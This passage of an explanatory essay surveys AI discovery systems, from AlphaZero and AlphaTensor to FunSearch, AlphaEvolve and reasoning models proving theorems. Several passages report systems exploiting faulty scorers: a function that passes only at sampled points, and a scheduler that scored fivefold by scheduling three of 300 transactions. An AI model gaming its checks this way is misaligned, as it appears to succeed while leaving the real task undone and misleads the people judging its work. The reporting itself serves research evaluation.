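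*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint, describes two tests that a candidate concept had to pass. The teaching test trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's moves in new ones. The novelty test checked whether positions from AlphaZero's own games could represent the concept better than positions from human games could. The preprint reports that the teaching test removed 97.6 per cent of candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 in every thousand.

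Four leading grandmasters then took part in a study: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint gives percentages without linking them to names. Converted into puzzles, they are:

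| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square to tempt a Black pawn forward, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could sacrifice the queen in one possible continuation. The grandmaster called the idea clever, and later solved two of four new puzzles on that concept after missing all four earlier ones.

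All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the puzzles differed before and after, and Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who studied other AlphaZero games. They did have a similar control for the student network, which learned less from random AlphaZero positions than from positions chosen to illustrate a concept. Some of the grandmasters' improvement may have come from learning to expect unusual moves. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero's style because he had co-written the study with McGrath.

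Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, nobody put those concepts into words. Schut and colleagues say that labels would oversimplify them, and describe one concept only roughly, as piece manoeuvres that span the board. The players learned from examples, like Polanyi's medical students at the bedside. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people can acquire some of AlphaZero's judgement than that they can make it explicit.

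### A weakness that self-play missed

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that also learned by self-play. Their programs won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help.

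A likely reason is that in self-play a program learns from the positions that arise between two copies of itself. If both copies misjudge the same kind of position, neither will exploit the mistake, so their games won't correct it. Good judgement in ordinary games therefore doesn't guarantee good judgement against an opponent who plays strangely on purpose.

Training KataGo against the attack didn't remove the basic weakness either. Learned judgement has the practical disadvantage that people can't correct it by adding a rule. When EURISKO made a bad change to a heuristic, it could write a rule against that kind of change. People understood the trick that beat KataGo well enough to use it themselves, but they could only train the network on more examples and hope that it generalised in the right way.

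### Matrix multiplication as a game

AlphaTensor used AlphaZero's method to search for more efficient ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. Such methods also work on large matrices, because blocks of a large matrix can be treated as the entries of a small one. Computers multiply large matrices constantly, so even a small saving adds up.

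Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game. A three-dimensional table of zeros and ones, called a tensor, represents the matrix multiplication. On each turn, the player subtracts a simple tensor that corresponds to one multiplication of numbers, and loses a point. The game ends when only zeros remain. The moves then make up a correct algorithm, which uses fewer multiplications if the player made fewer moves.

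AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and found better methods for several sizes of matrix. For multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix, it reduced the number of multiplications from 80 to 76. For two 4 × 4 matrices, Strassen's method needs 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic AlphaTensor didn't beat 49, and the later program AlphaEvolve returned to this case. AlphaTensor also found more than 14,000 different methods with 49 multiplications, where mathematicians had known only Strassen's.

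AlphaTensor's results were new and anyone could check them, so they are a stronger test of transfer than AlphaZero's move from Go to chess. Google DeepMind (2022) says that AlphaTensor started without any knowledge of existing methods. But the transfer took a lot of work. AlphaTensor had more than a trillion moves to choose from in most of the interesting cases, compared with hundreds in Go, and its developers had to design a new network for tensors.

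Fawzi and colleagues also trained AlphaTensor partly on solved examples. Breaking a tensor into simple tables is very hard, but adding up random simple tables easily produces a tensor whose solution is already known. They report that combining these examples with the real problem worked much better than training on either alone. AlphaTensor therefore didn't learn only by self-play, although the examples were randomly generated, not taken from mathematicians' earlier solutions.

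AlphaTensor's developers also turned one family of its results into explicit knowledge. The system had found efficient ways to multiply small skew-symmetric matrices by vectors. The developers noticed a pattern in these solutions, extended it to matrices of any size and proved that the general method was correct.

### Self-play that starts from a language model

*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. The model writes its own tasks about short computer programs and learns by trying to solve them. Suppose a program doubles each number in a list and adds up the results, turning the list 1, 2, 3 into 12. The model may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives 12, or work out the program from several inputs and outputs. A computer runs each program to check that it works and gives the same result every time.

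The computer takes the place of the rules of Go, since it can check an answer without human help. But training starts with a language model that can already write programs, because it has learned from a large body of text that includes programs and explanations written by people. "Zero data" therefore describes only the last stage of training, in which nobody supplies solved tasks. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, began with random weights.

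The obvious removal test would be to start *Absolute Zero* with random weights too, and the model would almost certainly fail to learn. Random legal moves in Go still lead to a finished game with a winner, but random characters hardly ever form a program that runs, so the model would get almost no successful tasks to learn from.

### Exhaustion and human share

AlphaGo Zero kept changing its play well into its three-day run. At 47 hours, its favourite corner sequence was one that professionals also play, but it later preferred a variation they hadn't known. Unlike AM, it always had an opponent that improved as it did. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that self-play can stop correcting a program's mistakes while serious ones remain. If AlphaZero's rating stopped rising, it might have learned all it could from its own games without having mastered chess or Go. It would be even harder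 to tell whether AlphaTensor had run out of discoveries, because mathematicians don't know the fewest multiplications needed even for 3 × 3 matrices.

The human share is very small when counted in halvings. Choosing the first move on an empty Go board takes about 8.5 halvings, and AlphaGo Zero did all of them without a human rule or example. Each of AlphaTensor's moves took about 40. But this count leaves out the work people did to create the search space. For AlphaTensor, mathematicians had already worked out that every way of breaking up the tensor gives a method of multiplication, which is restructuring in Ohlsson's sense. DeepMind's researchers then turned the tensor into a game that a program like AlphaZero could learn to play.

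## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: language models as the source of variations

AlphaTensor's network began with random weights, so it had to learn from scratch how to search. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, starts with a language model already trained on a large body of human-written code. The model proposes changes to a program, an automatic scorer tests the results, and the better programs go back to the model for further changes. AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, works the same way with stronger models and longer programs.

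FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have both found new mathematical objects that anyone can check. It is less clear how much these discoveries depended on the repeated search and how much on the language model's learned prior, which is a preference for some programs over others that the model acquired in training rather than from explicit code.

### One round of FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe the loop. The user writes a function that scores candidates, and a skeleton program with one short function left to evolve. FunSearch then repeats these steps:

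1. It takes two programs from a store of scored programs, favouring high scores and short programs.
2. It builds a prompt from their evolving functions. The worse one appears as version 0 and the better one as version 1, followed by the first line of an empty version 2.
3. The language model writes the rest of version 2.
4. The scorer runs the new program and rejects it if it crashes, takes too long or produces something invalid.
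5. If the program passes, it joins the store with its score.

FunSearch divides the store into separate populations, called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the search. Every four hours, it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

The language model, Codey, was not trained further for these problems. The researchers chose it for speed rather than quality and sampled about a million programs from it. They regard it as a source of varied, grammatical programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", which the scorer must then pick out.

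### A larger cap set

The cap set problem concerns points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with arithmetic modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. A cap set is a collection of these points in which no three add up to zero in every coordinate, so no three lie on a line. In two dimensions there are nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding any of the other five would complete a line. For example, adding (0,2) would complete a line with (0,0) and (0,1), because the three add up to (0,3), which equals (0,0) modulo 3.

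Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions. The eight-dimensional space has 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the number of possibilities at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, which has more than 760 digits.

FunSearch evolves a function that gives each point a priority, rather than searching through these sets directly. A fixed skeleton program uses those priorities to build a set, repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. At the start, the function gives every point the same priority.

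A simple priority function would prefer points with fewer 2s, so the program would first add all the points made of 0s and 1s. No three of these form a line, because three such digits add up to 0 or 3 only if they are all the same. Every remaining point would complete a line, so the program would stop at 2⁸ = 256 points in eight dimensions.

FunSearch evolved a function that gives a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. The function assigns each point a priority that depends partly on whether the point has the same value in mirrored positions, such as second from the start and second from the end. The researchers used the code to work out an explicit description of the set by hand. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set of this size.

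Mathematicians also want to know how fast cap sets can grow with the number of dimensions *n*. They measure this by the *n*th root of the size, which is 2 for the sets of 0s and 1s and about 2.18 for 512 points in eight dimensions. They call the highest value that these roots can approach the capacity. Earlier recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones had shown that the capacity is at least 2.2180. FunSearch evolved a better recipe, which raised the bound to 2.2184.

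The researchers then read the program and noticed that it handled twelve coordinates in four groups of three. They checked that rotating the three coordinates within any one group left the recipe unchanged. They restricted FunSearch to recipes with this kind of symmetry, a much smaller space that let it handle more dimensions, and this raised the bound to 2.2202. Noticing the symmetry was restructuring in Ohlsson's sense, and about four-fifths of the total gain came after it. The researchers could notice it because FunSearch produced a few lines of code, while the largest recipe, written out in full, has over 200,000 entries.

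### AlphaEvolve's results

FunSearch evolved functions of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). AlphaEvolve's prompts can include a description of the problem, relevant papers and the scores of earlier attempts. It used two Gemini models, a fast one to generate many suggestions and a stronger one to generate occasional better ones. It needed thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch used millions.

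In many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for an object rather than one that builds it directly. Each program gets the best object found so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One slow call to the language model can therefore start millions of trials that each take little compute.

AlphaEvolve applied this approach to multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, a problem on which AlphaTensor had been unable to beat Strassen in ordinary arithmetic. It found a method that uses complex numbers and needs 48 multiplications instead of 49. The saving compounds in larger matrices. Multiplying 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five levels of blocks, so the new method needs about 10 per cent fewer multiplications ((48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90). AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes.

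On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. Some gains were tiny, such as lowering a bound in a problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. It also raised the record for the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one, from 592 to 593 in 11 dimensions.

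Google also put some results to use. A short scoring rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average. Another evolved rule gave a 23 per cent speedup to a component used to train Gemini, which cut the model's total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve could therefore speed up the training of the models it runs on, though Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate.

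### Edits that make sense

According to Lenat and Brown, AM could search by making small edits to its concepts because Lisp suited them, but EURISKO needed a new language before it could do the same with heuristics. Genetic programming, an older method that evolves programs mainly through random changes, has a similar problem because its users must design the permitted changes by hand. Yu, Yang and Fan (2026), in *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization*, likewise say that earlier systems for designing heuristics often depended on hand-made building blocks, which restricted what the systems could find.

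FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work in ordinary programming languages, where most random edits produce nonsense. Their edits often make sense because the language model has learned from human code which changes belong together. In the matrix multiplication run, for example, AlphaEvolve replaced the program's optimiser, the part that adjusts the numbers in a trial solution, with one that also needed a setting called weight decay. More than a hundred lines further down, it added a range of values for that setting. On its own, the first change would presumably have crashed the program and the second would have done nothing, so a program that makes one random change at a time would have no basis for keeping either.

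A language model can therefore make a representation searchable even if nobody designed it for searching. This broadens Lenat and Brown's explanation, since the chance that a small change makes sense depends on what proposes the change as well as on the representation language. The model also tends to write code like a person's, which is usually shorter and more regular than random code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think this is partly why FunSearch tended to find symmetrical solutions, although they are rare.

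### How hints, scorers and the form of a problem change the result

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reported both its successes and its failures in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Setting up a problem usually took them up to a few hours, but what they put into the prompt and the scorer had a large effect on the results.

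The clearest example concerns Nikodym sets in a finite plane of *q* × *q* points. Every point of the plane must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to *q* log *q*. The researchers then told it, without saying how, that mathematicians could leave out about *q*^(3/2) points when *q* is a perfect square. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a number proportional to *q*^(3/2), and it eventually matched the known result. Ignoring constant factors, *q* log *q* is about 94,000 and *q*^(3/2) is over a million when *q* is 10,201.

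The hint contained no method, but it may have helped the model recall the construction, which was already in the literature. The researchers also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that insightful advice almost always improved the result.

The scorer mattered just as much. One problem is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. If the scorer counts touching cylinders, moving two closer together doesn't change the score until they touch, so the search can't favor arrangements that are closer to a solution. Scoring the distances between cylinders worked better and faster.

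AlphaEvolve also exploited faults in scorers. For example, when a problem requires a function to be positive everywhere, a scorer might check only certain points. If it checked only multiples of 0.1, the function cos(20π*x*) would pass because it equals 1 at each of them, even though it equals −1 halfway between. Georgiev and colleagues call such exploitation a "cheating phenomenon" and had to design scorers carefully to prevent it.

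To find results that hold for every size of a problem, the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for one general program and tested it on many sizes. AlphaEvolve often generalised better when they showed it solutions only for small sizes. For the three-dimensional version of the Nikodym problem, it proposed a promising but very complicated construction. The researchers simplified this construction by hand and obtained a better one, which Tao is publishing separately.

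In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) measured some of these effects using ShinkaEvolve, an open program similar to AlphaEvolve. Its standard prompt for a circle-packing problem contains expert advice, such as placing circles at the corners and edges. ShinkaEvolve reached the best published result for the program in all three runs with this advice, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

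Gideoni and colleagues also rewrote a problem about an uncertainty inequality, where lower numbers are better. With the original formulation, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods had all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Their new formulation allowed a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise, and all the methods they ran on it reached 0.3482, an improvement almost 20 times as large as the one from searching the original formulation.

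### How much does evolution add?

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, removing one component at a time. They removed evolution by giving the model the same initial program every time, and removed context by leaving added information about the problem out of the prompt. For matrix multiplication, they also tried using only a small language model. Performance fell significantly in every case.

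The test has some weaknesses. The researchers ran each version only three times, and both tasks were among those where AlphaEvolve had set records. Giving the model the same crude program every time is also a weak alternative to evolution, because every result is at most one round of edits away from that program. A fairer comparison would have the model write many complete programs from scratch and keep the best.

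Evolution should help when the model is unlikely to write the final program in one go but can reach it through changes that each raise the score. AlphaEvolve's best matrix program took 15 successive changes. Suppose the model has a 1 in 100 chance of proposing each one. If every change raises the score, the search can keep each one as it appears and needs about 1,500 proposals. Getting all 15 at once would take about 10³⁰ proposals. If the intermediate programs don't score better, the search has no basis for keeping them.

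Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine problems, with $20 for each method and problem. Independent sampling asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best. Conditioned sampling also shows the model some earlier programs that ran, but picks them at random rather than by score. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. These are three of the results, with AlphaEvolve's published scores for comparison. Higher is better in each row:

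| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may explain some of the differences. The simple methods don't always do well, as on the kissing number problem, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. The Heilbronn problem asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Seeing earlier programs clearly helped the model on this problem, but it didn't need to see the best ones.

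In comparisons like these, the ranking of evolutionary methods also depends on the budget, as Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution or Illusion?* On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) followed up in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* by counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Evolutionary prompts contain earlier programs and grow during the run, so one proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. Thirty million tokens would be enough for about 1,100 proposals at 27,000 tokens each, or 6,000 samples at 5,000 each. Comparing the two methods over the same number of attempts therefore gives evolution several times as much computing.

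With equal numbers of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 combinations of method and task. In the other three, all on a Heilbronn problem, it won by 23 to 28 per cent. This agrees with the table, where independent sampling did worst on Heilbronn. Oved and colleagues suggest that the problem allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones. They also point out that when the comparison ended, independent sampling had nearly levelled off but evolution was still improving, so a longer comparison might favour evolution more.

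One apparent success in these runs came from a faulty scorer. The task was to schedule 300 transactions, and the winning program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this trick. When the researchers required every transaction to appear, evolution's advantage fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. Selection had spread the trick through the population, much as EURISKO's credit system rewarded a heuristic for adding its own name to other discoveries.

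Other evidence favors evolution over repeated prompting. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes using evolution to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. In runs of 64 proposals, evolution kept improving, while prompting the model without feedback gained little after the first few attempts. But the comparison matched the number of proposals, not the number of tokens. Many other systems have no such comparison. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with a random search on the same budget.

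Independent sampling keeps the language model and the scorer, so its good results suggest that these two account for most of the performance on many problems. How good the model has to be seems to depend on the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch's results weren't very sensitive to the choice of model, provided it had been trained on enough code. Georgiev and colleagues beat a published bound for a few dollars by running a cheap model many times, but it couldn't find the most elaborate Nikodym constructions. They also found that using a strong model alone sometimes worked less well than occasionally mixing in a weaker one, perhaps because the weaker model added variety.

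### Storing ideas instead of programs

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve store programs and scores, but a score doesn't show why one program did better than another. *ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to find the reasons by looking for pairs of programs with a large difference in score that its current list of ideas doesn't explain. A language model reads each pair and suggests a feature that differs between the two programs, such as the use of a particular optimisation step to refine the answer. Another model checks every stored program for this feature, and the system keeps the idea if it helps to separate high scores from low ones.

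The system then instructs the model to add or remove particular ideas in new programs, and favours instructions that have worked well. It reserves some attempts for random exploration, which is necessary because no number of scores can show which of two ideas matters if they always occur together.

If ten yes-or-no ideas determine the score, there are 1,024 combinations, and a system that treats the combinations as unrelated has to test them all. When each idea adds a fixed amount to the score, a system needs to estimate only ten amounts and a starting value. Real ideas often interact, so the reduction in testing will usually be smaller.

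Chen and colleagues tested ExpEvolve on 11 mathematical tasks with 200 programs each, comparing it mainly with conditioned sampling. ExpEvolve usually gave better final results, and in the best case it needed a fifth as many programs. The benefits also appeared with four other language models.

ExpEvolve's method resembles EURISKO's work on Traveller, where the program compared winning and losing fleets and wrote rules that might explain the difference. ExpEvolve also turns some of its experience into explicit knowledge that a person can read. But the model could easily produce a plausible explanation that treats a coincidence as a cause, so each idea is only as reliable as the evidence for it.

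### The vocabulary and verifier gaps

Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that current systems search well within a given representation but seldom decide for themselves to change it. They identify a vocabulary gap, the difficulty of inventing and keeping useful new concepts, and a verifier gap, the difficulty of judging a concept whose value will show only in later work. Entropy, for example, became valuable through theories and technologies that didn't exist when physicists introduced it.

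They propose two conditions for a useful new concept. First, it must shorten the solutions to a family of problems by more in total than the length of its own definition. For example, a function that takes 40 symbols to define might shorten ten programs from 30 symbols each to 20, which reduces the total, including the definition, from 300 symbols to 240. Second, it must make some previously unreachable solutions reachable with the same amount of search.

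The formal version needs repair because it gives infinite length to any problem that the system can't solve within its budget. If the new concept makes such a problem solvable, the total length before was infinite, so any finite total afterwards counts as a saving, however long the concept's definition is. The first condition would work as intended if it counted only problems that were already solvable.

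The evidence from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve mostly supports Cao and Yang's diagnosis. People noticed the symmetry that led to the best cap set bound and widened the class of functions in the uncertainty problem. In both cases, changing the search space produced a larger gain than the preceding search. Gideoni and colleagues similarly describe the open-endedness of current systems as "confined", because users set the most important parts of the problem.

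AlphaEvolve isn't completely confined, however. It can define new functions, and a general programming language can express any procedure a computer can carry out. Its matrix program gained several new components. But AlphaEvolve has no way to identify a component worth naming and adding to its vocabulary for unrelated problems. Cao and Yang acknowledge that a program called DreamCoder does this in a limited way, by turning recurring fragments of its solutions into reusable functions, but only for a fixed range of tasks and with a scorer that people supply.

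Their most ambitious example is a model that has never learned any mathematics but invents the concept of number after seeing five apples and seven chairs. They say no current system does this. AM took a similar step from lists to numbers, although its Canonize operation was designed almost specifically for that step. Modern language models are hard to test this way because their training data is full of text about numbers.

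The verifier gap seems harder to close. A scorer for cap sets can reward a larger set, but not a symmetry that will be useful only in a later search. Cao and Yang suggest letting many systems explore and keep apparently useless concepts for a while, as communities of scientists do. This would preserve more good concepts, but it would still eventually require a way to choose among them.

### Transfer, exhaustion and human share

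The loop works in more fields than any earlier program's method. AlphaEvolve has worked on pure mathematics, data centres and computer chips. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve also improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. The loop works across these fields partly because the language model has learned something about all of them. Other groups have reproduced the approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

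But each new field needs its own automatic scorer, which Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's main limitation. FunSearch also needed scores that distinguish small improvements. Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave theorem proving as an example of an unsuitable task, because it is unclear how to score a partly successful proof.

The point at which a search stops finding improvements depends on the method and on how people have set up the problem. In the comparison by Oved and colleagues, the last doubling of the number of independent samples improved the best score by 0 to 3.6 per cent, depending on the task. In the uncertainty problem, every method stopped at the same value until people changed the formulation. The loop doesn't retrain its language model, so results from one run improve the model's suggestions in the next only if somebody puts them in the prompt. Novikov and colleagues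 propose training later models on AlphaEvolve's results, which might remove this limit.

People still decide what the system should look for. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), AlphaEvolve's users must describe the problem, have a scorer, and usually supply a simple initial program. In the work the paper describes, experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions. The few hours per problem that Georgiev and colleagues report cover only the initial setup, and their prompting improved with practice.

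The language model adds a human contribution that is harder to count. Suppose a useful edit is 100 characters long. Singling it out from all strings of that length, drawn from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, takes about 657 halvings of the possibilities. If one in every 100 of the model's proposals is useful, the scorer accounts for about 6.6 of these halvings and the model for the other 650. This exaggerates the model's share, since many different edits might work equally well and no sensible program would type characters at random. Still, the model does most of the narrowing, and it learned to do this largely from code that people wrote. Unlike DENDRAL's chemists, who knew which problem their rules were for, these programmers were working on other things, and nobody can list which parts of their work the model used to find a cap set.

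## Recent discoveries by reasoning models

FunSearch's developers thought theorem proving was poorly suited to their program. Less than three years later, reasoning models, which are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer, were proving theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. No outside scorer grades the unfinished work, so the model has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

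### Searching in text

A language model writes one token at a time, picking each from probabilities that depend on the text so far. To turn it into a reasoning model, developers give it problems whose answers a computer can check and let it write at length before answering. Training then raises the probability of the kinds of working that led to right answers. People don't have to supply the working, much as they didn't have to supply games for AlphaZero. But unlike AlphaZero, the model starts with what it learned from a huge amount of human text, including mathematics.

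A reasoning model searches for a solution by writing, and the text it has written serves as its memory of the search. It might try a small case, guess a pattern, find a counterexample and go back to an idea from twenty pages earlier. AlphaZero chooses between branches with a formula that uses the number of times it has visited each one, whereas a reasoning model has no such formula and drops an idea when "this doesn't work" becomes a likely continuation of the text.

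Developers often run a model inside additional software called a harness. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Rethlas, a harness that loops between a generator, which writes a proof, and a verifier, which looks for errors. GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof of a result about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 inside the loop found a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu works on these systems and selected the examples, so the examples show that checking can help but not how often it does.

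### Adding a formal proof checker

A model can also write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If a step fails, the model receives the error and can try again. The kernel does not score partial proofs, but it is a very reliable final test.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose somebody wants a proof of Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes, but the Lean statement covers only even numbers up to 100. Lean would accept a proof of this trivial statement.

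The written proof may also differ from the Lean proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) shows that the Lean code does not faithfully translate the paper. In several places the code puts stronger conditions on how fast certain functions can change. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen, who led that study, still thinks the code contains a solution, just not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A reader could therefore correctly believe the theorem but learn a faulty argument for it.

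### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*, so that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.001, every large enough set has fewer than *n*^1.001 such pairs. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Nine mathematicians then published a shorter version of the proof, which they had checked, with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

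The old way to get many unit distances is to use a fine square grid in which many steps of length 1 lead from one grid point to another. If the spacing is 1/5, one such step goes 3/5 across and 4/5 up, because 3² + 4² = 5². There are 12 steps altogether, including the plain ones up, down, left and right. A spacing of 1/65 allows 36, because 65 is 5 × 13 and both primes are sums of two squares. Each further prime of this kind triples the number of steps, but the finer grid also has more points. The 5 multiplies the number of points by 25, the 13 by 169 and the next such prime, 17, by 289. Because these factors keep growing while the number of steps only triples, the number of unit distances never outgrows the number of points, *n*, by a fixed power.

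The model's proof instead uses larger and larger number systems. Mathematicians treat the grid points as complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where 5 factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and the extra steps come from these factors. A number field is made by adding the roots of an equation to the ordinary fractions, and its degree measures its size. In a field of high degree, one ordinary prime can split into many factors, so a fixed set of primes can supply more and more steps as the degree grows.

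This means that each doubling of the number of steps no longer requires multiplying the number of points by a larger factor than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that each increase in degree multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of steps by 2. With *n* points, the number of steps is then always about *n*^0.1, which gives roughly *n*^1.1 unit distances.

As the degree rises, the numbers in a field usually spread out and factorisation becomes less orderly, which could cancel the gain. However, Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that there are infinite towers of fields, each inside the next, in which the spreading stays under control. This also limits the disorder in factorisation. The proof uses fields higher and higher in such a tower, takes points from a high-dimensional space and projects them onto the plane.

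Alon and colleagues trace most of these parts to earlier work. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument to produce suitable numbers from primes that split. Coding theorists had long used the towers to build codes and pack spheres, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already constructed towers with better properties than the model's argument required. Others had counted numbers of absolute value 1 in a single fixed field, but letting the degree grow without limit was new for this problem. Mathematicians had thought of looking for counterexamples in number fields, but most experts probably believed the conjecture and so had less reason to persist.

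The nine also found the model's argument more complicated than necessary. It used many primes, but one of the nine, Will Sawin, saw that a single prime was enough. In their simplified version, the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014114 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). Even with that exponent, ignoring constant factors, the number of unit distances per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 2 × 10²¹.

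The mathematicians mostly recognised the parts but had not seen them combined. Liu reports that many consider the result worthy of a top journal because the method was novel. Enlarging the number system instead of the list of primes looks like restructuring in Ohlsson's sense. Simon could reply that it was recognition, since papers on the towers and on the distance problem had already been published, and a model trained on both might connect them more easily than a specialist in either.

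### What the written steps leave out

Part of the model's working is public. In it, the model wrote that the best arrangements of points might need number fields of enormous degree, and that this might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". This looks like the decisive idea, and the model stated it in plain English. But the text doesn't show why the model pursued this remark rather than one of many others. The model's weights determined the probabilities used to select the sentence, and the text records only the sentence itself.

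A smaller choice shows the problem more clearly. The model used a type of tower based on the number 3, although the type based on 2 is slightly simpler, and Alon and colleagues could not find out why it did so. One line of the working mentions possible "nuisances" with the simpler type but doesn't explain what they are. Even when a model writes a reason, it may be one that people typically give at that point in a proof rather than the cause of the model's choice. The people in Polanyi's shock experiment were similarly wrong about which cues they were responding to.

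There is also some evidence that models share preferences they don't state. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by the results each proof relies on. AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled human ones, and this held across different models. A learned prior should produce this pattern, though the comparison can't show what the preference consists of.

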